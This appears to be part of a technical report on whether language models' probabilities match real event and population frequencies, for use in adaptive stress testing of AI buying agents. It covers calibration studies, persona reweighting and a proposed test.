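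Larger models have this problem too. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of calls. When they specified a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B, all 200 calls returned A. For some targets, the log-probabilities of the top two options differed by more than 14 nats. A 70/30 split is a gap of 0.85 nats, so recovering it would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

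To find out when the narrowing happens, Jang and colleagues used OLMo-2, whose developers released the model from every stage of training. They asked the model to sample from five simple distributions and measured the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move for the samples to match the target.

| Stage of OLMo-2 | Mean distance from the target |
|---|---|
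| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised instruction tuning | 0.321 |
| After preference learning | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

The base model already showed some distance, which grew at every stage. Base models from three other families averaged about 0.2, while their instruction-tuned versions ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Reinforcement learning can't be the only cause, because one of those models is Mistral 7B, whose developers describe its instruction tuning as supervised.

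A year earlier, West and Potts (2025) had found a similar pattern in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, which compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions. Asked for a random number from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions chose 7 far too often. The base model also chose 7 most often, but its distribution was roughly ten times closer to uniform.

Another test was a hiding game against an opponent that could read the model's probabilities and always searched the most likely place. The score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, and a player who hides at random scores about 71. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 51, the best post-trained version scored 6, and the other three post-trained versions scored between −30 and −38. In the market of buying agents, a supplier who can predict when an agent will buy could exploit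 that agent in the same way.

When the 70-billion-parameter models wrote ten random numbers in a row, however, three of the four post-trained versions were closer to uniform overall than the base model, partly because they avoided repeats, which a truly random sequence contains. This is a serious flaw for a stress test, since a model that avoids repeats will underestimate how often two port delays happen on successive days.

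### Restoring the spread

Post-trained models can often describe a distribution that they cannot sample from. In Jang and colleagues' tests, the average distance from the target distribution was 0.52 when models were asked for one sample at a time and 0.03 when they were asked for the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues use this in verbalized sampling, where a prompt asks for several responses, such as five stories about a bear, with a probability for each. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as output from a direct request and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

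The probabilities a model states may still reflect how often people write about something. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the names of US states, the stated probabilities matched how often each state appeared in RedPajama, a large collection of training text. That is good for recovering the base model's distribution, but a tester who asked for notices with probabilities might get probabilities that match how often each event appears in news stories, with fires overrepresented.

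Training can also partly correct a model's probabilities. Arabi and colleagues rewarded a model for outcomes that were too rare in a batch of its own samples and penalised it for those that were too common. The probability of heads fell from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still eight times too high. Their best method without training removed only 19% of the error.

In spectrum tuning, Sorensen and colleagues start from a base model and train it on more than 40 sources of varied data, including opinions, collections of texts and random draws. On new tasks, they compared the models' probabilities with the target frequencies using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. Averaged over the tasks and three model families, it was 0.069 for the spectrum-tuned models, 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the post-trained ones. Base models put only about half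 their probability on valid answers, compared with over 90% after spectrum tuning. (The scoring rescaled the valid answers to add up to 1, so this flaw does not show in the divergence.)

A tester doesn't need any of these methods when records give an event's probability, because ordinary code can then draw the event, as in the two-stage draw for importance sampling.

### Fine-tuning on a company's records

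Unlike reward training, supervised fine-tuning minimises the divergence between the distribution of the training texts and the model's distribution, as Korbak and colleagues explain. With enough training, the model gives each kind of text roughly the share it has in the training set. Whether this improves or damages the likelihoods depends on how the texts were collected.

Suppose 1,000 trading days contain one fire, 50 port delays and 949 quiet days. A model trained on one log entry per day should move towards a fire probability of 0.001, which is correct. Two other collections would give different results:

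- If the company files reports only on days with an incident, one report in 51 describes a fire. The model's probability for a fire will move towards 2%, 20 times the daily rate, although fires and port delays keep the right ratio to each other.
- If staff write five documents about the fire and report only one port delay in five, the collection has five fire documents for ten port-delay reports. The ratio is then one to two, when it should be one to 50.

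Fine-tuning on a company log with no fires would lower the model's probability of a fire, although the company may only have been lucky. Fine-tuning therefore shifts reporting bias from the web to the company's own files, where the company can at least count what it left out.

Jang and colleagues' results suggest that extra training is not harmful in itself. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on trillions more tokens than its base model, most of them not instruction data, and its samples were slightly closer to the targets (0.168 against 0.203). Samples from the instruction-tuned version of the same base model were farther from them (0.540).

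Arabi and colleagues report that supervised training on target probabilities can make a model match those probabilities, but it weakened the model's general abilities in their experiments. That matters less for a model that only scores notices, since another model can write them. Sorensen and colleagues limit training to one pass through the data, because longer training can make a model memorise its examples. These results make fine-tuning on daily logs a promising way to get a disturbance model, but they come from surveys and random draws, which are very different from records of supply interruptions.

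### Likelihoods of reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of working before its final reply, and commercial providers usually hide most of it. Let *z* be the hidden reasoning and *y* the notice that the user sees. The probability of the notice is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it:

$$p(y) = \sum_z p(z)\, p(y \mid z)$$

The token probabilities of the notice give only *p(y | z)* for the one chain the model wrote. Suppose 90% of the model's chains plan a quiet day, after which "fire" has a probability of 0.001. The other 10% plan an incident, after which "fire" has a probability of 0.9. Averaged over chains, the probability of "fire" is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.091, which is a log probability of −2.4 nats. A single run would give either −6.9 or −0.1 nats.

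A tester can estimate the sum by drawing many chains and averaging the probabilities. Averaging the log-probabilities instead would give about −6.2 nats in this example, or a probability of 0.002, which is about 45 times too low. But if the model considers a fire in only one chain out of 10,000, a sample of 100 chains will almost certainly miss it.

Grouping texts by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues do, handles the sum. A tester can treat the reasoning and the notice as one string and put every string that reports a fire in the same group. In practice, the tester runs the model many times and counts how often it reports a fire, which also works without log-probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues found that chain-of-thought reasoning broke calibration even in base models, as their theory predicted, because the model can't determine its answer before it has reasoned.

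The same issue affects buying agents that reason. If the tester can record every token, they can calculate the exact joint probability of an agent's reasoning and its order. But a search for the most likely path would then favour orders that the agent always reaches by the same chain of reasoning, just as it favours events with a single stock phrase.

### Access to log-probabilities

Testers who run open-weight models on their own computers can read the probability of every token. The studies above did this with models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families, whose base versions were also available to download.

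*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a commercial gateway to more than 500 models, returned log-probabilities on request. Support for this among the largest providers seems to be shrinking, though most of the evidence comes from users' posts.

OpenAI's reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, according to an error message quoted in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* A user in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says this has been true since o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A January 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum reports that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 do return log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but not when the reply has to follow a fixed format. This restriction is unfortunate for stress testing because notices with fixed fields are the easiest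 to score.

J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, though the older 2.5 Flash did. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users report that the feature stopped working on Gemini 3 and 3.1 from one day to the next, and one user also lost it on 2.5. Testers who rely on a commercial model should send a trial request to check that it returns log-probabilities, and save every score, since the same request may fail a week later.

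Even when an interface reports likelihoods, it usually does so only for the tokens of the model's own reply. A tester who wants the likelihood of a notice written by a person or another model needs an interface that scores supplied text. Sorensen and colleagues also note that many companies restrict access to their base models, so the distribution a tester would most like to use may be unavailable.

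### Generating with one model and scoring with its base

One compromise is to have a post-trained model write the scenarios and its base model score them. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on factual questions in *BaseCal*. An instruction-tuned model answered each question, and the base model's average probability for the answer's tokens was taken as the confidence in that answer. The table gives the calibration error on an easier and a harder set of questions.

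| Model that answered | TriviaQA, own score | TriviaQA, base score | SQuAD, own score | SQuAD, base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

The base model was better in every case, and over all five sets of questions it cut the error by an average of 42.9% compared with the best alternatives that need no labelled data. But errors of 0.2 to 0.3 on SQuAD are still large, and the study tested confidence in answers, not how often events happen. The loss on messages that people wrote is better evidence for scenarios, and it also favours base models. Kauf and colleagues' plausibility tests favour them too, though less strongly.

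When a tester draws from the tuned model and weights by the base model, the importance weight is the base probability divided by the tuned one, which at the optimum is *Z* exp(−*r*/*β*). The texts that the reward discouraged therefore have the largest weights. In the earlier example, the fire notice has 148 times the weight of the port delay, but the tuned model hardly ever writes it, so the estimate is prone to under-coverage unless ordinary code chooses the event before the model writes the notice.

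Base models also need examples. Sorensen and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of base-model outputs were valid when the prompt only described the task. Three example notices in the prompt would help the base model recognise the format, but if all three report fires, they will also raise the likelihood it assigns to another fire. The examples should therefore cover different events, including a quiet day, and the tester should use the same ones for every notice that the search compares.

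## Checking personas and scenarios against known frequencies

A tester can measure how far a model's probabilities are from real frequencies wherever someone has recorded those frequencies. For personas, censuses and surveys usually record how many people have a given age, job or opinion, but no such counts exist for supplier notices. Studies of simulated people therefore give the most direct evidence on whether a language model can supply a disturbance model.

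### Who the models invent

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens as a model writes more of the persona. They drew 1,000 people per US state from census tables of age, sex and race. Six open models then added detail in stages, from measurable facts such as income to free descriptions, producing about a million personas. A model then voted and answered survey questions as each persona.

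When Llama 3.1 70B generated both the persona details and the votes, the plain census personas came closest to the real result of the 2024 presidential election. Each stage of added detail moved the vote further towards the Democrats, who won every state when the personas included free-form descriptions. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although those results were probably in the models' training data. Yi-34B's votes leaned heavily to the right instead, so a tester can't apply one correction to every model.

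The descriptions also became more positive as they grew longer, and words about hardship or social difficulties were absent. A stress test of the buying agents needs anxious buyers and unscrupulous ones, and such a generator tends to leave both out.

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five models the answers to a personality questionnaire and asked each model to describe the person behind them. The 826 sets of answers came from simulated respondents modelled on a group that was 79% female. GPT-4o made 26% of its personas female, and GPT-3.5 made 91% female. GPT-4o also made 99% of its personas white and 0.1% conservative. The shares for these two models varied little over ten repetitions, with standard deviations of at most 2.5 percentage points, so drawing more personas would not remove the error.

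The study then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that covers hostility and impulsiveness, and GPT-4o's share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89%. An AST search over personas would also push traits to extremes, and could change attributes the tester did not mean to vary.

Models do better when they generate survey records for a well-documented population. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) compared records from GPT and Gemini models with real data for Colorado and Mississippi. The average Jensen-Shannon divergences, where 0 means identical distributions, were between 0.022 and 0.046. The models reproduced the sex ratio almost exactly and matched Colorado more closely than Mississippi.

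### The average and the spread

Simulated people often get the average answer roughly right but vary too little around it. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used 22 candidate questions and registered its predictions in advance. Simulated respondents ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The correlation for the variance of the answers was 0.31, below the study's threshold for significance. The simulated respondents agreed with each other more than people do.

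The simulation also missed some differences between groups. It predicted that city and county residents would keep their windows open for almost the same length of time, but the real city residents kept them open longer.

Too little spread makes unusual cases too rare, as it did for the gusts in the flight example. If real and simulated buyers both order 100 units on average, and their orders follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 30 for real buyers and 15 for simulated ones, orders above 160 units are about 700 times too rare in the simulation.

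Other survey studies find the same narrowness. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that several existing methods concentrate their predictions on a few answers to two World Values Survey questions. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) finds less diversity in agents built from demographic facts alone than in agents that also had a person's survey answers.

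*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), an older paper, points the other way. It put questions from the American Community Survey to many models and found their answers much closer to an even split than to the population of any US state. Instruction tuning did not generally bring them closer to the population. Those figures include an adjustment, and Jang and colleagues note that reordering the options alone moves a model's answers towards an even split. The size of the spread and the direction of the error therefore depend partly on how the tester asks the questions.

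### Tokens, samples and stated shares

A tester can get a distribution of answers from a model by reading the token probabilities of the answer letters, counting the answers over many samples, or asking the model what share of people would give each answer. For a one-letter answer at a temperature of 1, the counted frequencies approach the token probabilities as the number of samples grows.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the methods on two sets of opinion surveys and a new set of ratings of 235 books. Its version of sampling asked for 30 answers in a single reply. The table gives the total variation distance from the human answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

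| Model | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature adjusted | 30 answers in one reply | Stated shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

Giving every answer the same share would have scored 0.363, better than the unadjusted token probabilities of all three models. For each model, stated shares came closest to the true distribution. The comparison is a little unfair to the 30-answer method, because even 30 draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average.

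Jang and colleagues found a similar gap with separate calls. They had GPT-4o answer 100 Pew Research Center survey questions as 100 different personas. The distance from the real distribution was 0.46 for the pooled answers and 0.22 for the shares that the model stated in a single call. When they repeated 100 persona-question pairs 50 times each, 57 pairs gave the same answer every time. Using the demographics of the actual respondents did not help (0.48). Varying the question wording, the option order and the persona's position in the prompt reduced the distance to 0.36 at no extra cost.

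In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested models on recorded facts about health, work, education and crime, rather than on opinions. They used ten US datasets to build 169 templates for questions such as whether a person of a given age has ever used marijuana. They read the token probabilities of the answer letters and averaged them over different orders of the options. In a second version, the model chose a probability range from a list, where most ranges were five percentage points wide.

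A score of 100 means the model's distribution is statistically indistinguishable from the data, and 0 means it is no better than an uninformed guess. On questions that give one fact about a person, the best open models averaged 22 from token probabilities and 41 from stated probabilities. With two to five facts, the scores were 17 and 33.

On 63 of the harder questions, always answering with the average for the whole population scored 46. Plečko and colleagues point out that every model would score close to 0 if this baseline were the zero point. GPT-4.1 scored 0 on 11 questions, and scored 0 on all of them again when it could search the web.

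Stated shares therefore come closest to the known frequencies in all three studies, but a distance of 0.22 can still hide large errors on small groups. A model could leave out a group that makes up 5% of the population and add only 0.05 to its distance. The stated share also isn't a likelihood of the persona's text, so a search can't use it to score freely written personas.

### Reweighting to a census

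When the real share of each persona type is known, a tester can weight the model's personas to match. In an invented example, a trade body's census finds that 70% of purchasing managers order as needed, 25% chase discounts and 5% hoard, but a language model asked for buyer personas produces the three types in different proportions.

| Type of buyer | Census share | Model share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
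| Orders as needed | 70% | 90% | 0.78 |
| Chases discounts | 25% | 9.5% | 2.63 |
| Hoards | 5% | 0.5% | 10 |

Each weight is the census share divided by the model share, as in importance sampling. The likelihood of a failure that only a hoarder triggers was scored ten times too low, which lowers its log-likelihood by 2.3 nats.

That difference is enough to change which failure AST returns. Suppose the price doubles when a hoarder is buying during a port delay or an ordinary buyer is buying during a warehouse fire. Port delays happen on one day in 20 and warehouse fires on one day in 1,000. If buyer types and events are independent, the model's shares give the hoarder path a probability of 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00025 and the fire path 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, so the search returns the fire path. With census shares, the probabilities are 0.0025 and 0.0007, which makes the hoarder path about 3.6 times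 as likely as the fire path.

Weighting reduces precision because some personas count for more than others. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 1,000 personas in the model's proportions, it is about 587. The loss is worse for hoarders, the group that matters here, because there are only five of them in the 1,000. If two of them cause a price run, the weighted estimate is 2% of buyers, and if three do, it is 3%. As with notices, it is better to have ordinary code choose each persona's type first, either in the census proportions or with extra hoarders that the tester then weights down.

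Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, reweighted Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a set of one million personas from NVIDIA. They sorted the personas into 204 cells by sex, age group and province, then weighted each cell by its official population share divided by its share of the personas. The weights ranged only from 0.87 to 1.24 because the set was already close to the official figures. The method fails if a cell contains no personas, but the smallest cell had 246.

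The largest error in any subgroup's share was 1.81 percentage points against the April 2026 register and 0.56 points against the 2024 census of Korean nationals. The register had shifted by 1.6 points in the 15 months to April 2026, so Song and Hong advise users to repeat the adjustment with current statistics.

### Correct shares and wrong combinations

A set of personas can match the known frequency of each attribute but not of their combinations. In another invented example, 5% of buyers hoard, 5% control very large budgets, and 2% do both. A generator that assigns the two attributes independently matches both 5% figures but gives both attributes to only 0.25% of personas, an eighth of the correct share. The buyers it underrepresents are probably the ones who can double a price on their own. Reweighting the personas to match the two 5% figures would not help, because they already match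 and every weight would stay at 1.

Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, found errors of this kind in Nemotron-Personas-Korea. Its shares by age, sex and province are very close to official statistics. But its documentation states that sex, income, education and field of study affect a person's occupation independently, and the combinations with occupation are badly off:

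- Women are 29% of plant and machine operators in the personas and 10% in official figures.
- Among graduates in education, 40% of the personas have professional jobs, compared with 83% in a survey of Korean graduates.
- About 1% of male personas aged 19 to 25 are on active military duty, while Bae estimates 26 to 29% for men aged 19 to 22, when most Korean men serve.

The survey of graduates is from 2018 and covers a different group of people, so part of the second gap may not be due to the generator. Bae also found that the American version of the data had too many women in male-dominated jobs. The French version matched its official reference in all six job categories that Bae checked.

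A statistical model chose these attributes and the language model only wrote the descriptions, so the study is evidence about independence assumptions and provides little evidence about token probabilities. Language models also have trouble with combinations of attributes. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites research in which neither persona prompting nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations between answers in the World Values Survey. It also cites a test in which a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical way to join separate distributions, matched the best language-model respondents without using a language model.

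If the records include a full cross-table, a tester can weight each cell so that every combination has the correct frequency. If they give only separate totals for age, sex and province, the tester can use raking, which adjusts the weights to match each set of totals in turn and repeats until all three match. Raking reduced the distance in Song and Hong's data from 0.0181 to 0.0073, and the remaining distance comes from errors in the combinations. *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* (2025) builds its populations from cross-tables where they exist and requires an explicit statement of any independence assumption used to fill the gaps.

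*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) starts from real social media posts and selects personas until the set matches a target population. Its personas did better than widely used persona sets on seven tasks. But even a perfectly matched set doesn't ensure that each simulated person behaves realistically. If simulated hoarders panic less than real ones, the estimated failure rate will be wrong even with correct census weights.

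### A test for scenarios

The same kind of check could show whether likelihoods match how often events happen. It needs events with known frequencies, such as port delays, supplier insolvencies, strikes and warehouse fires.

1. Collect about 100 types of event with recorded frequencies, from common to rare, and include the quiet day. Each should occur at least ten times in the records, which keeps the standard error of its frequency to about a third of its value.
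2. Write every event in the same template with several wordings, and add up the probabilities of wordings that mean the same thing.
3. Score the events with a base model and its post-trained version at several temperatures, and ask both models to state the frequencies as a comparison.
4. Compute the rank correlation between scores and records, and the calibration slope.
5. Run AST once with the model's likelihoods and once with the recorded frequencies, and compare the failures that it returns.

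A hundred events should be enough for step 4. A rank correlation of 0.31 could easily have arisen by chance across the 22 survey questions above, but across 100 events it would be clearly different from zero.

The calibration slope is *b* in the line that best fits

$$\log f(e) = a + b \log p(e)$$

where *f(e)* is the recorded frequency of event *e* and *p(e)* is the model's probability. A perfect model has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. A slope below 1 means that the model exaggerates the differences between common and rare events. The three types of buyer have a rank correlation of 1, since the model puts them in the right order, but a slope of only 0.51. This is why the test needs both numbers.

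If the model chooses the event with a single token, temperature *T* divides every log-probability by *T* and adds a constant, so the slope becomes *bT*. A temperature of about 2 raises a slope of 0.51 to about 1 and changes the model's 90, 9.5 and 0.5% to 71.5, 23.2 and 5.3%, close to the census. A tester needs to recompute the rank correlation at each temperature only when the text is longer than one token.

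The intercept *a* matters when paths contain different numbers of events. If a model makes every event ten times too likely, a path with one event is ten times too likely and a path with three is 1,000 times too likely. The search would then favour three mild notices over one fire just because that path has more events.

A tester can fit *a* and *b* on half of the events, check them on the other half, and then apply them to events without records. Such recalibration has had mixed results. Meister and colleagues halved GPT-4's error by adjusting the temperature, but this barely helped Llama 3 70B. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* found that fine-tuning on an earlier wave of the survey restored the ranking of questions by variance, though the variance stayed too low. Plečko and colleagues report only a limited gain from fine-tuning on samples of the real data.

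Recalibrating with a line also can't change the order of events, so plane crashes would stay above motorcycle crashes if the model ranks them by how often they appear in web text. A tester should therefore check whether the errors are larger for events that the press covers heavily. If they are, the fit needs a term for press coverage.

In a small market, the comparison in step 5 can be exact. With 30 events and three types of buyer there are 90 combinations, so the tester can simulate all of them many times and find the true top failures without a search. One useful measure is the recorded probability of the failure ranked first by the language model's likelihoods, divided by that of the failure ranked first by the records. In the hoarder example, this is 0.0007 ÷ 0.0025, or 28%. Another is the number of failures that appear in both top-ten lists. In a larger market that needs a search,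 the tester should also repeat the search with the same probabilities, since two runs may disagree by chance.

A high rank correlation in step 4 doesn't guarantee a good result in step 5, because a search tends to pick the events that the model scores too high.

### How much of the test exists

The benchmark by Plečko and colleagues comes closest to steps 1 to 4. It has templates, recorded frequencies, token probabilities and stated probabilities, and it compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning made no substantial difference overall, improving some models and worsening others. But the benchmark's questions are about people rather than events, and its score adds up absolute differences, a measure the team chose in order to avoid sensitivity to low-probability events. A stress test needs that sensitivity. A model that gives a 0.1% event a probability of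 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but this score barely penalizes it.

*Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (2023) made a narrower comparison, between the probabilities that models give to the names of 127 countries and the number of English speakers in each. It averaged over different prompts so that the result did not depend on one wording.

No published study appears to have run step 5, so nobody has shown whether AST returns the same top failures under a language model's likelihoods as under recorded frequencies. Personas would be the easiest place to start because the census tables already exist. A tester could give the same buying agents one set of personas, run the search once with the model's probabilities and once with the census shares, and see whether the hoarder ranks first in both.
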